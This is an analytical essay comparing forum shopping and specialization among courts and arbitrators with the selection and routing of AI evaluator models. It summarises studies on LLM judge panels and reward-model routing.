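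The most valuable thing East Texas offered patent owners was probably a trial. Summary judgment lets a judge end a claim before trial when the evidence leaves a jury nothing to decide. Accused infringers ask for it much more often than patent owners do. Patent owners won only 29 percent of the summary judgments that courts granted, but more than 60 percent of trials. A judge who rarely grants summary judgment therefore helps patent owners as a group without deciding any case in their favor. From 2000 to mid-2015, summary judgment ended 0.8 percent of patent cases in East Texas and 3.7 percent elsewhere. East Texas judges also made parties ask permission before filing for summary judgment, but only in patent cases.

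Other practices looked neutral but had unequal effects. The district required both sides to hand over all relevant documents early, without waiting for a request. Defendants that made and sold products had far more documents than plaintiffs that only owned patents, so the rule cost the defendants more and gave them a reason to settle. Judges also often made a group of defendants share the same amount of courtroom time as the single plaintiff received.

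Patent owners also needed to know that their cases would stay in the district. Beginning in December 2008, the Federal Circuit ordered the district to transfer patent cases ten times in several years, but the share of cases transferred fell from 9 percent in 2000–2008 to 5 percent in the years up to mid-2015. Klerman and Reilly read the decline as resistance to the Federal Circuit. They acknowledge that the rulings may instead have deterred patent owners with no link to the district from filing there, leaving fewer cases that needed a transfer.

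All of this depended on the Federal Circuit's reading of the venue law, which for decades had let patent owners sue large companies in practically any district. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2017 in *TC Heartland v. Kraft Foods*. Since then, patent owners have had to sue an American company either in the state where it is incorporated or in a district where it has infringed the patent and has a regular and established place of business. Many technology companies had no such place in East Texas, and Apple closed its two stores there so that it wouldn't have one either. The district's share of patent suits fell to about 10 percent.

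The Western District of Texas includes Austin, where nearly every large technology company has an office. Alan Albright, a former patent litigator, became the judge in Waco in 2018 and used conferences, dinners and webcasts to encourage patent owners to file there. The Waco division received five patent cases in the two years before his appointment and more than 2,000 in his first three years. In 2021, he had almost a quarter of the national total. This concentration lasted until July 2022, when the district's chief judge ordered that patent cases filed in Waco be randomly assigned among twelve judges.

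Albright set fast schedules, rarely transferred cases and declined to rule early on whether inventions were eligible for patents. By May 2023, he had held 21 jury trials, and patent owners had won 11 of them. Under Priest and Klein's model of settlement, a court can heavily favor one side and still have an unremarkable win rate like this one, near one half.

Juries also attracted patent owners to East Texas. Patent owners won 72 percent of jury trials there, compared with 61 percent nationally, and many lawyers credit the local jurors. Favorable juries make a judge who sends cases to trial more attractive to patent owners, so the two explanations are compatible. Juries alone would not explain why filings rose sharply only after Ward arrived, or why Waco went from five cases to thousands. Anderson also compares East Texas with the Eastern District of Oklahoma, which received two patent cases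 in a decade.

Some of the best evidence that judges influence filings comes from courts that changed their procedures. In the late 1990s, patent owners favored the Eastern District of Virginia for its quick trials and fairly predictable judge assignments. When the cases began to slow the court, its judges granted more transfers and assigned cases across the whole district, and patent owners began filing elsewhere. In Philadelphia, the head of a state trial court said in 2009 that attracting mass injury suits could help with the court's budget problems. The court restricted some of its plaintiff-friendly procedures in 2012, and filings soon fell by 70 percent. Neither court's jury pool had changed in any obvious way.

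### Were these courts just faster and more expert?

The East Texas court attracted patent owners far more than the companies they accused of infringement. A company that expects a patent owner to sue can choose the court by filing first and asking for a declaration that it has done nothing wrong. From 2000 to mid-2015, the district received 15.1 percent of all patent cases but only 2.5 percent of these suits. Klerman and Reilly used such suits to test the claim by the court's defenders that it drew cases because it was quick, predictable and knowledgeable about patents. Those qualities should help both sides, so accused infringers should have filed there too.

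Jurisdiction rules explain some of the gap, because a company seeking a declaration may have to sue where the patent owner is based. Klerman and Reilly therefore looked at 37 such suits from 2012 and 2013 in which every patent owner had its main office in East Texas. The companies could have filed all 37 there but filed only two. In the same years, patent owners brought a quarter of their infringement suits in the district.

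This is strong evidence that accused infringers avoided the court, but weaker evidence about its judges. A company might avoid its opponent's home district anywhere because it fears local jurors. A comparison with patent owners based in Chicago, for example, would show how much of the avoidance was specific to East Texas.

Speed and expertise also do not explain well when East Texas became popular. Ward had almost no patent experience when he started, while California's judges had a good deal. The median time to a patent trial in East Texas rose from 1.8 years between 2000 and 2007 to 2.3 years afterward, still slightly faster than average, but the district's share of cases kept growing. A fast schedule also favors plaintiffs, because they can prepare for months before filing, while defendants start on the day the complaint arrives.

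Scholars have had the same argument about large corporate bankruptcies, in which the company's managers and advisers usually choose the court. By the end of 1996, Delaware's bankruptcy court had 87 percent of the big cases. Lynn LoPucki found that 54 percent of the firms that reorganized in Delaware between 1991 and 1996 failed again within five years, compared with 31 percent in New York and 14 percent in other courts. LoPucki blamed judges who, to keep attracting cases, approved whatever the managers proposed.

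Kenneth Ayotte and David Skeel replied that firms with poor prospects may sensibly choose a quick, cheap procedure, in which case Delaware attracted firms that were already likely to fail and did not cause their failures. The same problem makes win rates hard to compare across courts, and LoPucki's raw figures cannot resolve it. A bankrupt company also often needs new loans to keep operating, and the lenders can demand a say in where it files. To the extent that they do, the company no longer chooses the court alone, and the court has to satisfy people who lose money if the company fails.

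LoPucki also conceded that competition had made judges more accessible and their procedures more predictable. But the defense of competition depends on the assumption that courts improve only things like these, which is doubtful because the party choosing the court cares about speed mainly as a way to get a better result for itself.

### The litigants who had nowhere else to go

A judge with a thousand patent cases also has criminal defendants, prisoners and civil rights plaintiffs waiting, most of whom had little choice of court. Klerman and Reilly report that the median time to trial in non-patent cases in East Texas rose by almost 40 percent after 2007.

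Researchers whom Gugliuzza and Anderson cite examined whether the quality of decisions in non-patent cases also suffered. Patent appeals bypass the regional courts of appeals, so a surge in patent suits adds to the trial judge's workload but not to that of the judges who review the non-patent cases. The researchers compared crowded periods and judges with uncrowded ones. Some judges moved through their cases faster when their courts were crowded, and appeals courts reversed their non-patent decisions more often. The harm was associated with judges who had shown a preference for patent cases, which suggests that they gave more of their limited time to the work they liked.

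How busy a court is may affect which losing parties appeal, so some of the rise in reversals could come from a different mix of appeals. The finding is plausible and worth testing in other courts.

An AI judge doesn't get tired, and a developer can run more copies of it when outputs pile up. Crowding could still happen where capacity is fixed, such as when a system sends doubtful outputs to a few human reviewers. If one product team's outputs filled the queue, other teams' outputs would be reviewed more hastily or wait longer. This is an inference from the court evidence, but a developer could check it by comparing the reviewers' error rates in busy and quiet weeks.

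### Seven motives on a fixed salary

Gugliuzza and Anderson ask why judges would want the extra work, and they identify seven motives:

1. **Interest or experience.** Ward called patent cases intellectually challenging, and Albright had handled them in practice. Ninety-four judges volunteered for a federal program that gave them more patent cases than they would normally receive.
2. **Better work than the alternative.** Patent cases come with skilled, well-paid lawyers. Ward said that nothing would be worse than hearing only railroad workers' injury claims.
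3. **Prestige and fame.** Judges known for patent cases receive invitations to speak at conferences, often in expensive resorts. A few have won promotion to a court of appeals.
4. **Beliefs about the law.** Albright strongly favors jury trials in patent cases and cited that view when he refused to pause cases while the Patent Office reconsidered a patent.
5. **Benefits to the local economy.** Visiting lawyers need hotel rooms, offices and local co-counsel. Samsung, a frequent defendant, built an ice rink across the street from the Marshall courthouse.
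6. **Resources for the court and people close to it.** Waco gained an additional magistrate judge, who assists the district judge. One of Albright's former law clerks received $709,714 from litigants in half a year as a court-appointed technical adviser.
7. **Later careers.** Ward joined a law firm with a large patent practice after leaving the bench. Of 96 former federal trial judges offering their services through two large arbitration firms, 38 advertised extensive patent experience.

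Judges have openly described their interest in the work, while the evidence for financial motives comes from who benefited. Klerman and Reilly doubt that the first East Texas judges foresaw any economic boom. But once local lawyers had retrained and hotels had expanded, a judge who turned patent cases away would have hurt neighbors and former colleagues. Courts can therefore start competing for cases for one reason and continue for another.

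A court's location also affects whether it competes for cases. Judges in a big city get interesting cases without trying, and few people there notice whether the courthouse is busy. In a small district, a few judges can easily agree on a policy, the gains are visible, and most of the companies that bear the costs are elsewhere.

Specialization may strengthen some of these motives. Patents and bankruptcy are the two fields of federal law with the most competition for cases, and bankruptcy judges are specialists by design. Anderson suggests that specialists gain more from a full docket because it justifies their position and raises their standing as experts. Two fields are too few to establish a pattern, but anyone creating a specialized court has reason to limit its ability to attract cases.

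### Judges and arbitrators who lived on fees

Researchers have to infer why judges on fixed salaries compete for cases. The motive is clearer for English judges before 1799, because part of their pay came from litigants' fees. From 1600 onward, plaintiffs could bring most property, contract and injury claims in any of three courts: the Common Pleas, the King's Bench and the Exchequer. In a 2007 study that Klerman and Reilly summarize, Klerman argued that letting plaintiffs choose the court made the common law more favorable to them.

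The King's Bench competed the most aggressively of the three. Its judges enforced more oral contracts, recognized few defenses and offered a cheaper and faster way to recover land, and it grew from a minor court into the dominant one. Parliament eventually passed a statute restricting the enforcement of oral contracts, and a separate court, Chancery, created defenses that the common-law judges had not. Adam Smith, however, credited the competition with swifter justice. The same fees could have produced both the speed and the favoritism toward plaintiffs, since a judge paid by the case gains from working quickly and from pleasing the people who bring cases.

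A system for resolving disputes over internet domain names, such as a company's web address, adopted the same arrangement in 1999. Anyone who registers a name must agree to arbitration if a trademark owner complains. The trademark owner picks an arbitration provider from an approved list and pays its fee, and the provider then usually picks the arbitrator. The domain name's owner has no say in either choice unless they pay a substantial fee for a panel of three.

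Michael Geist and Milton Mueller, the first researchers to analyze the results, found that trademark owners won more often with the two providers that came to dominate the market. A third provider, where trademark owners won less often, closed in less than two years. One of the dominant providers issued eleven press releases in mid-2001, ten of them publicizing victories for trademark owners.

The providers had fairly similar lists of arbitrators, and some people were on several, but the dominant providers gave more cases to arbitrators who ruled most often for trademark owners. Arbitrators with a reputation for protecting domain owners seldom or never decided a case alone. Providers placed them on panels of three, where the other two could outvote them.

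Jay Kesan and Andres Gallo later used more elaborate statistics on the same market and concluded that efficiency, not bias, explained which providers succeeded. Klerman and Reilly suggest that the system may have improved by then, or that month-by-month data could miss reputations that form over years, but they don't resolve the conflict. The press releases and the pattern of appointments are harder to explain by efficiency, but they come from the system's first years.

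Fees can influence a public agency too. Gugliuzza and Anderson cite research showing that the US Patent Office tends to favor granting the kinds of patent that bring it larger fees.

### What keeps an AI judge in use?

An AI judge has no salary, reputation or later career, so most of the seven motives don't apply to it. The domain-name system suggests that this may not matter much. Arbitrators there could decide every case honestly, with no thought of future work, and the results would still drift toward trademark owners if someone else kept appointing the arbitrators who tended to favor those owners. With AI judges, the relevant motives are those of the people who buy them, configure them and decide which ones to keep.

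Suppose an evaluation company divides its work equally among the three judges that accept 30, 50 and 70 percent of the same outputs. Clients renew more readily after good scores, so every quarter the company multiplies each judge's share by its acceptance rate and rescales the shares to total 100 percent. Even if no judge changes its standards and nobody intends the result, after five quarters the most lenient judge handles 83 percent of the outputs, and the overall acceptance rate has risen from 50 to 66 percent.

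This drift is faster when the judges differ more. Each adjustment raises the average acceptance rate by the variance of the judges' rates (weighted by their shares of the work) divided by the current average. In the example, the first step is 267 ÷ 50, or about 5.3 points. If the judges accepted 40, 50 and 60 percent instead, it would be 1.3 points. Halving the spread cuts the first step to a quarter but only halves what a party gains by choosing a judge once.

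Complaints could have a similar effect on a single judge. For example, a judge might make 100 wrong rejections and 100 wrong acceptances a month. Developers report 60 of the wrong rejections because each one delays their work, while users notice and report 10 of the wrong acceptances. If the company fixes every reported error, 40 wrong rejections and 90 wrong acceptances remain, so the judge has become more lenient even though each correction was right.

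Whether selection goes this way depends on whom a false acceptance harms. A developer that uses a judge to find faults before customers do, or to filter training data, is harmed when the judge misses them, so it has good reason to replace a lenient judge with a stricter one. A developer that needs a passing score to release a product or win a contract benefits from a lenient judge, at least in the short run. Different teams in one company may have these opposing interests, in which case the team with the release deadline should not decide which judges to keep.

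Commercial contracts in New York and lenders in bankruptcy suggest another remedy, which is to let someone who would be harmed by a bad decision help choose the judge. A customer and a developer could agree on the judge before either has seen the outputs. Evaluation companies would then compete on accuracy, as long as the customer can tell an accurate judge from a lenient one.

The idea that companies select lenient AI judges is an inference from how people choose and pay human evaluators. The closest parallels are the domain-name arbitrators and the pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, whose selection and pay researchers changed in an experiment. A company can easily test the inference by running every new judge on the same set of expert-labeled outputs before retiring the old one. If acceptance of the bad outputs rises from one judge to the next, the company has been selecting for leniency,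 whatever its reasons for each replacement.

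## Do specialized judges decide better?

Specialization may give judges more reason to compete for cases, but a legal system could accept that drawback if specialists decide better. In *Specializing the Courts* (2011), the political scientist Lawrence Baum discusses the higher quality, greater efficiency and more uniform law that advocates expect from specialization. He calls these benefits the "neutral virtues" because they favor no side in a dispute. The evidence is stronger for efficiency than for quality.

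### What specialists gain and lose

A generalist judge who hears one tax appeal a year must learn the field for that case or decide it with a shallow grasp of the law. Patent cases can be even harder, because the judge may also have to understand a microprocessor or a molecule. Damle (2005), in *Specialize the Judge, Not the Court*, connects this problem to the growth in federal litigation, from 33,376 new district court cases in 1904 to 323,604 in 2003. A specialist doesn't have to relearn the subject each time. Even Henry Friendly, who doubted that the division of labor suits judging, made an exception for fields with their own language, such as tax and patents.

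Regional courts of appeals can read the same statute differently, and the Supreme Court hears too few cases to settle every conflict. Those conflicts mostly disappear when Congress sends all appeals on a subject to one court. The legal scholar Rochelle Dreyfuss studied the Federal Circuit in 1989, seven years after its creation, and concluded that patent law had become more uniform and easier to apply. Damle replies that uniformity was the natural result of giving one court the last word in the vast majority of patent cases. Uniformity therefore doesn't show that the court decided cases correctly, since a court that was consistently wrong would have made the law just as uniform.

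Giving one court exclusive control of a subject also ends competition between courts. When several courts answer the same question, lawyers and judges can compare their reasoning, so each court has a motive to explain itself well. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, called this "yardstick competition." Simon Rifkind, a former federal judge, warned in 1951 that specialist patent judges and lawyers would develop a language outsiders could not follow and would stop defending their assumptions to anyone else. In 2004 Dreyfuss observed that other appeals courts rarely cited the Federal Circuit, which is some evidence of the isolation Rifkind predicted.

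The Hruska Commission, which Congress created in the 1970s under Senator Roman Hruska, worried about appointments to specialized courts. An industry with a lot at stake in one small court has a strong reason to influence who sits on it, and few other people pay attention. A generalist judge decides cases affecting many opposing groups, so they all have a reason to watch the appointment. The commission also feared that expert judges would hold firm policy views and impose them where the law requires judges to defer.

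Expertise probably improves some parts of a judge's work more than others. In *Judging, Expertise, and the Rule of Law* (2012), Chad Oldfather applies psychological research on experts to judges and treats the value of specialization as dependent on the task. People develop reliable intuition when a task has regular patterns and they soon learn whether they were right. A judge who reads hundreds of patents should get quicker at seeing what each one covers. But the judge learns little about how a ruling affected later inventors, and an appeal, if there is one, comes years later. Practice should therefore help most with technical evidence and case management, and least with open policy questions.

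Antitrust law also looks suited to specialists, because judges have to evaluate economic evidence. Douglas Ginsburg, a federal appeals judge, and Joshua Wright, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission, weigh the case for specialized antitrust courts in *Antitrust Courts: Specialists Versus Generalists* (2013). Michael Baye and Wright found that parties were less likely to appeal antitrust decisions by judges with basic training in economics. But Angela Diveley and Wright found that appeals courts reversed the commission, an expert body that decides some antitrust cases, more often than they reversed generalist trial judges. A short course in economics may therefore provide some of the benefit that advocates expect from a specialized court, without giving one court exclusive control of the field.

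### An expert on every panel

Most proposals for specialized appeals courts copy the Federal Circuit, limiting the court to certain subjects and giving it exclusive control over them. Damle would keep the general courts and specialize the judges inside them. The model is Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, where each justice takes responsibility for certain subjects. When a case on one of those subjects reaches the full bench, the responsible justice, called the rapporteur, studies it first and writes a report that can exceed a hundred pages. The report covers the facts, the precedents and both sides' arguments, and ends with a recommendation. The other justices read it, discuss the case and vote.

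In Damle's version for American appeals courts, every panel of three would have one expert and two judges from outside the field. Suppose a court has five judges, two of whom are experts in criminal law. For a criminal appeal, the court would draw one of those two at random and fill the other two seats from the three non-experts. For a tax fraud case, the court could choose an expert in whichever field dominates the case, or include both a criminal expert and a tax expert on the panel.

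The expert would need at least one outsider's vote, which would limit the effect of a narrow outlook. Every judge would still hear every kind of case, so no industry would have a special reason to try to influence who is appointed. Courts in different regions would also continue to review one another's reasoning.

Damle also expects more consistent law. A court of thirty judges can form 4,060 panels of three, but only 1,500 if five of the judges are tax experts and each tax panel includes exactly one of them. That drop overstates the change, since the chance that two tax panels share at least one judge rises only from 28 to 33 percent. The chance that two tax appeals have the same lead judge rises more, from about 3 percent if any of the thirty can lead to 20 percent if only the five experts can.

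The weak point is that the two outsiders might not check the expert. By one estimate, the German justices are unanimous in more than 90 percent of their reported cases. Donald Kommers, a scholar of the court, writes that rapporteurs have to win their colleagues' consent, but busy justices who deferred to whoever had read the file would also agree often. It is hard to tell from the court's records whether the justices were persuaded or deferred.

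An AI system could copy Damle's design by giving a specialized judge's written report to two general judges before they vote. The developer could measure deference directly by inserting reports with known errors and counting how often the general judges reject the recommendation. The idea that the design would work as well with AI judges is an inference from the courts.

### The Patent Pilot Program

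Congress came closest to a field test of specialization with the Patent Pilot Program, a ten-year trial it created in 2011. Fourteen district courts took part. Representative Lamar Smith, quoted by the legal journalist Ryan Davis, told the House in 2006 that judges improve with practice, so those who concentrate on patents should be reversed less often.

Judges in the participating courts could volunteer to hear more patent cases, and those who did were called designated judges. Each court first assigned new patent cases at random among all its judges. If a judge who had not volunteered declined a case, the court reassigned it at random to a designated judge. Designated judges still heard other kinds of cases, so the program tested a mild form of specialization.

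The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, tracked the results. According to the legal news service MLex, the center's data showed that designated judges' cases moved about 15 percent faster on average, settled more often and produced fewer appeals. On appeal, the Federal Circuit affirmed their decisions about as often as those of other judges. The program ended in 2021.

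The Federal Judicial Center's *Patent Pilot Program* (2016), a report on the first five years, found that halfway through the program, designated judges' cases were still as likely to lead to an appeal as other judges' cases. It also found that the Eastern District of Texas had more patent cases, more cases before designated judges and more settlements than any other court in the program. Judges there were competing for patent cases, so unless researchers compare judges within the same court, they may credit specialization with some effects that are particular to East Texas.

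Judges' choices also influenced who heard which case. Volunteers probably liked patent work, and the other judges may have declined the most technical cases. If so, the designated judges had harder cases, and an equal affirmance rate would be a respectable result. But some of the other judges who kept their patent cases may have been as experienced as any volunteer, which would hide a benefit of expertise.

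Researchers can avoid these problems by grouping cases by the judge first drawn at random, even if another judge finally heard them. Suppose designated judges keep all their cases and the other judges pass 40 percent of theirs to designated judges. The draw then determines which type of judge hears the case in 60 percent of cases. If the two groups' outcomes differ by 3 percentage points, the effect in those cases is 3 ÷ 0.6, or 5 points, provided that handing a case over does not itself affect the outcome.

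### Does affirmance measure quality?

Smith's prediction was about reversals, and Semet, in *Specialized Trial Courts in Patent Litigation*, also treats fewer reversals as the sign of greater accuracy. Reversals are a convenient measure because appeals courts publish their decisions. But these courts review only the rulings that a losing party thinks are worth challenging, and they defer to the trial judge on many points.

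Davis reports that the Federal Circuit affirmed the vast majority of patent decisions, whether or not the judge belonged to the program. Because both groups' rates were already high, there was little room for improvement, and a modest improvement would be hard to detect. A study would need about 900 appeals from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in affirmance from 80 to 85 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level.

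Two groups of judges can also have equal affirmance rates when one makes fewer errors. Suppose ordinary and designated judges each decide 1,000 cases, losing parties appeal 100 of the first group's decisions and 80 of the second's, and the Federal Circuit affirms 80 percent of both. It reverses 20 ordinary judges' decisions and 16 designated judges' decisions, so the designated judges have a fifth fewer reversals per case. This may have happened in the pilot, which had a lower appeal rate. But the pilot also had a higher settlement rate, and a settled case usually produces no appeal however well the judge handled it, so researchers would have to count appeals per contested ruling.

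Even a perfect count of reversals would measure agreement with the reviewing court rather than accuracy. A trial judge who learns to predict the Federal Circuit will be reversed less often, even on points where that court is wrong. In the antitrust comparison, generalist courts were reviewing an expert commission, so the generalists may have been wrong in some of the reversals. The pilot therefore supports the claim that volunteers with more patent cases handle them faster, but it leaves largely untested whether they decide them more accurately.

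AI developers can measure accuracy more directly, by comparing each judge's decisions with expert labels. But they can't rely on Smith's idea that practice makes judges better, because an AI judge with fixed parameters doesn't learn from the outputs it evaluates. Any specialty has to come from its training, instructions or tools, and the developer has to find out whether it has one.

### Choosing a panel from a labeled sample

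In *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) present a method for finding specialists among AI judges and deciding when to call them. The developer runs every candidate judge on every output in an audit set, a small collection of outputs with trusted labels, and then splits the set into three parts. The developer uses the first part to learn what each combination of verdicts implies about an output, the second to select the judges, and the third to test the selection.

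For any panel S, the method looks up how often outputs with the same combination of verdicts turned out to be good. That share becomes the panel's estimate for a new output. The panel's risk, R(S), is the average squared difference between the estimate and the true label, where a good output counts as 1 and a bad one as 0. The value of adding judge j is the resulting fall in risk:

g(j | S) = R(S) − R(S ∪ {j})

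Suppose judge A accepts half of all outputs, and 80 percent of the outputs it accepts are good, compared with 20 percent of those it rejects. The risk is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. Adding an exact copy of A leaves the risk unchanged, so the copy's value is zero. Judge B agrees with A on two-thirds of the outputs. When A accepts, 90 percent of outputs are good if B also accepts and 60 percent are good if B rejects. When A rejects, 10 percent are good if B also rejects and 40 percent are good if B accepts. Adding B lowers the risk to (2/3 × 0.09) + (1/3 × 0.24), or 0.14, so B's value is 0.02.

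If the developer passes every output with an estimate above 50 percent, B changes no decisions in this example and accuracy stays at 80 percent, although the developer now knows better which outputs are doubtful. A developer who cares mainly about false acceptances would need a measure that penalizes them more heavily than squared error does.

The method adds judges one at a time. At each step it finds the judge with the highest value after costs and adds it if

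g(j | S) − λ × cⱼ > τ,

where cⱼ is the judge's cost, λ sets how heavily cost counts, and τ is the minimum worthwhile gain, normally 0.005 in the experiments. Once no judge meets this test, the general panel S is complete. The method then repeats the search within each kind of output that the developer has defined in advance, called a slice. An output from slice f goes to the general panel plus any judges added for that slice.

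Zhu and colleagues sort judges into three roles. A complement adds enough value across all outputs to join the general panel. A specialist adds enough in only one slice of outputs, so the system calls it just for those. A copy adds too little anywhere to be called at all. A judge's role depends on which judges are already on the panel. Two prompts for the same model may each work well alone, but the second can become a copy once the panel includes the first.

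The experiments used pools of language models, most of them fairly small, and, for some tasks, a verifier that needs little compute. Each figure is an average over ten random splits of the data.

| Task | Best single judge | All judges | Selected judges | Judges called per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar: which answer follows the instruction? | 68.2% | 66.9% | 73.3% | 3.5 |
| JailbreakBench: is the response unsafe? | 83.5% | 84.1% | 85.3% | 2.3 |
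| Hard GSM8K: is the mathematical reasoning valid? | 62.5% | 66.7% | 68.4% | 2.9 |
| Arena: which answer did the human prefer? | 62.6% | 61.9% | 62.6% | 1.0 |
| MATH-500: is the answer correct? | 91.7% | 93.1% | 92.0% | 1.7 |

The LLMBar result is the strongest evidence for routing. On the Arena data, the method stopped after one judge, and calling all seven was slightly less accurate. On MATH-500, calling every judge was more accurate than selecting a few.

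Seven judges can do worse than one because the panel relies on estimates. Zhu and colleagues prove that an additional judge can never raise the risk if those estimates are exact. But seven two-way verdicts can form 128 combinations, and the LLMBar audit left 418 pairs for building the panel, or about three per combination on average, so many estimates rested on almost no data.

A trained model that weights and combines all the verdicts has fewer quantities to estimate. On LLMBar it reached a risk of 0.180, compared with 0.188 for the selected judges. Such models had the lower risk in nine of the ten settings Zhu and colleagues report, sometimes by a tiny margin, but they needed a verdict from every judge on every output. Combining the verdicts is usually the better choice for a developer who can afford all the calls. Selection is mainly useful for keeping most of that benefit at a third or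 half of the cost.

### How much do the specialists contribute?

The selected panels benefit from both a good choice of general judges and the routing of some outputs to specialists. On JailbreakBench, Zhu and colleagues also ran the method without specialists, which allows the two advantages to be compared. Accuracy was then 82.6 percent with 1.9 calls per output, so specialists added 2.7 points, or about four of the 149 test responses in each split, for an extra 0.4 calls per output. The method selected specialists in only four of the ten splits for responses that an existing classifier had marked safe, and in two of the ten for those it had marked unsafe.

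On LLMBar, the choice of specialists was unstable. Even the routes that Zhu and colleagues present as typical appeared in only five or six of the ten splits. Halving the audit set hardly changed accuracy, which was 73.7 percent, but only about a quarter of the judge assignments found in either the half-data or the full-data plan were in both. Raising the threshold τ from 0.005 to 0.020 cut the calls from 3.5 to 2.0 and increased accuracy to 74.4 percent, which suggests that some judges added at the lower threshold were not helping. A developer could reasonably trust the panel's overall accuracy while doubting that a particular judge is an expert on a particular kind of output.

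The route key also made LLMBar easier than ordinary use. In some of its pairs, people deliberately made the worse answer look attractive, and the router identified those pairs from the benchmark's labels. Real users' requests have no such labels, so a developer would need another model to recognize misleading answers, with its own cost and errors.

The method's most dependable benefit may be that it detects duplicate judges. When Zhu and colleagues added four exact copies of one judge to the LLMBar pool, the selected panel did not change. A method that weights judges by estimated reliability counted the copies' verdicts as separate evidence, and its risk rose from 0.206 to 0.286. Real judges are rarely exact copies, but they often make the same mistakes.

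### One reward model for each pair

Unlike Zhu and colleagues, who choose judges to evaluate finished outputs, Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, choose them during training. Their system, BayesianRouter, handles preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers from the model being trained. A reward model selects the better answer, and training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like it. Running all four reward models on every pair would take a lot of computation, so the router picks one for each pair.

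Before training starts, the router learns from 50,402 pairs that people have already labeled. Wu and Lu recorded which reward models agreed with the human label on each pair. A small language model converts the pair into a list of numbers, h, and each reward model n has its own list, Eₙ. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives a score, sₙ = h · Eₙ. When one reward model was right about a pair and another was wrong, the training pushes the score of the correct one higher. The router's estimate of the chance that model n is the better choice than model m is

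1 / (1 + e^−(sₙ − sₘ)).

Once the main training begins, the router represents its uncertainty about each reward model's list with a normal distribution, initially centered on Eₙ. For every new pair, it draws a random list for each reward model from these distributions, computes the scores and chooses the reward model with the highest score. A reward model with an uncertain score sometimes gets a high draw, so the router keeps trying it and gathers more data on it. This technique is called Thompson sampling.

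Wu and Lu first tested the router before the main training, on pairs that at least one of the four reward models judged correctly. On 1,723 pairs from a source the router had learned from, the reward model it chose was right 90.3 percent of the time, compared with 81.4 percent for the best single reward model. On 2,939 pairs from a different benchmark, the router's choice was right 87.9 percent of the time and the best single model 87.7 percent, a difference of eight pairs.

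On the second benchmark, one reward model did judge mathematics better than the others. It was right on 90 percent of the mathematics pairs, while none of the others exceeded 81.2 percent. On factual pairs it was right on only 77.6 percent, while another model reached 84.3 percent. The router scored 86.8 percent on mathematics, which was worse than sending every mathematics pair to the first model. It had learned which judge to use for familiar pairs, but only part of that knowledge carried over to new ones.

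The full system, which keeps learning during training, produced better models than any single reward model on all five of Wu and Lu's benchmarks, but the margins over the best single one were small. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, was 75.7 percent, compared with 74.5 percent for the best single reward model, a difference of about 15 of 1,319 questions. The largest gain, 2.5 points on MT-Bench, amounts to two of its 80 questions. The gain could be larger in practice, because a developer doesn't know beforehand which reward model will be best. Picking a reward model at random for each pair gave 73.5 percent on GSM8K.

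The router's feedback is a greater concern than the size of these gains. Training has no human labels, so Wu and Lu reward the router when the main model's training loss is low. The loss on a pair of answers is log(1 + e^−m), where m measures how far the main model has already moved toward the answer the reward model prefers. If the main model has moved toward the first answer by 1, the loss is 0.31 when the reward model prefers that answer (m = 1) and 1.31 when it prefers the second (m = −1). The router therefore gets a higher reward for choosing a judge that agrees with the main model, whichever answer is better.

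The evaluation company whose clients renewed after good scores drifted toward lenient judges in the same way. Here the drift would favor agreeable judges and could happen without anyone intending it. Wu and Lu found no such harm when they replayed the 2,939 labeled pairs. Updating the router raised its share of correct verdicts from 87.9 to 88.2 percent, but that router had first learned from human labels. A router that learned only from the training loss reached 85.7 percent, less than the best single reward model. As a long training run supplies more feedback, the initial human labels count for less, so a developer should keep checking the router against new human labels.

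### When does specialization pay?

Suppose a share q of all outputs belongs to the specialist's field. The specialist is a points more accurate than the general judge on those outputs and b points less accurate on the rest. The router correctly sends it a share t of the outputs in its field and mistakenly sends it a share f of the others. The net gain in accuracy is

q × t × a − (1 − q) × f × b.

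In Wu and Lu's results, the best mathematics judge beat the best overall judge by 8.9 points on mathematics and trailed it by 6.7 on factual pairs. Suppose all outputs are one kind or the other, and the router identifies each kind correctly 80 percent of the time. If 20 percent of the outputs are mathematics, routing adds about 0.35 points. If only 10 percent are, it loses about 0.5 points, because mistakes on the much larger factual group outweigh the benefit. Routing breaks even when about 16 percent of the outputs are mathematics.

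A rare specialty therefore needs either a very accurate router or a specialist that does little harm outside its field. Code is a good candidate because it is easy to recognize and a verifier can run it. Patent and tax cases are similar, since the subject is usually clear from the complaint and technical knowledge matters. The separate judges for legality and ethics in the expert orchestration proposal are less promising because their fields have vague borders and experts may disagree about the labels needed to test whether a specialist judges better.

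Posner's yardstick argument applies once the specialist is in place. If every mathematics output goes to one judge, the developer won't notice when a newer general judge becomes better than the specialist, which can happen within months. The developer could keep comparing the two by also sending a random 2 percent of mathematics outputs to a general judge. With 10,000 such outputs a month, both judges would evaluate 200, and if they disagreed on 15 percent of those, a human expert would have 30 to read.

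## Who decides which cases go to the specialist?

A specialized judge can improve decisions only if the right cases reach that judge. The Federal Circuit hears patent appeals, so someone has to decide what counts as a patent appeal. That decision depends largely on the complaint, which the plaintiff writes.

### The plaintiff's wording

Congress gave the Federal Circuit appeals in cases "arising under" patent law. The statute that opens federal courts to claims under federal law uses the same words, and judges apply the same test to both statutes. Under this test, the well-pleaded complaint rule, a judge considers only what the plaintiff must say to state a claim and ignores defenses, even those the plaintiff predicts in the complaint.

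A well-known early example is the 1908 case *Louisville & Nashville R. Co. v. Mottley*. The Mottleys won against a railroad at trial, but the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed because their own claim did not depend on a federal question. The only federal question was whether the Constitution defeated a defense they expected the railroad to raise.

Under this rule, a lawsuit can depend entirely on patents without being a patent case. Christianson, a former employee of the gunmaker Colt, sold parts for the M16 rifle. Colt told customers that Christianson's business was misusing its trade secrets, and Christianson sued under antitrust law. According to the Supreme Court's *Christianson et al. v. Colt Industries Operating Corp* (1988), Christianson then asked for judgment on the sole ground that Colt's patents disclosed too little to be valid, so the secrets they should have revealed had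 lost their protection. The trial court agreed and invalidated nine patents.

The complaint, however, had mentioned patents only in passing, and Christianson might have won without patent law, for example by showing that Colt had given permission to use the information. These alternatives kept the appeal away from the patent specialists. A case arises under patent law if patent law creates the plaintiff's claim, or if the claim necessarily depends on a substantial question of patent law. When a complaint supports a claim with several theories, the claim depends on patent law only if every theory does.

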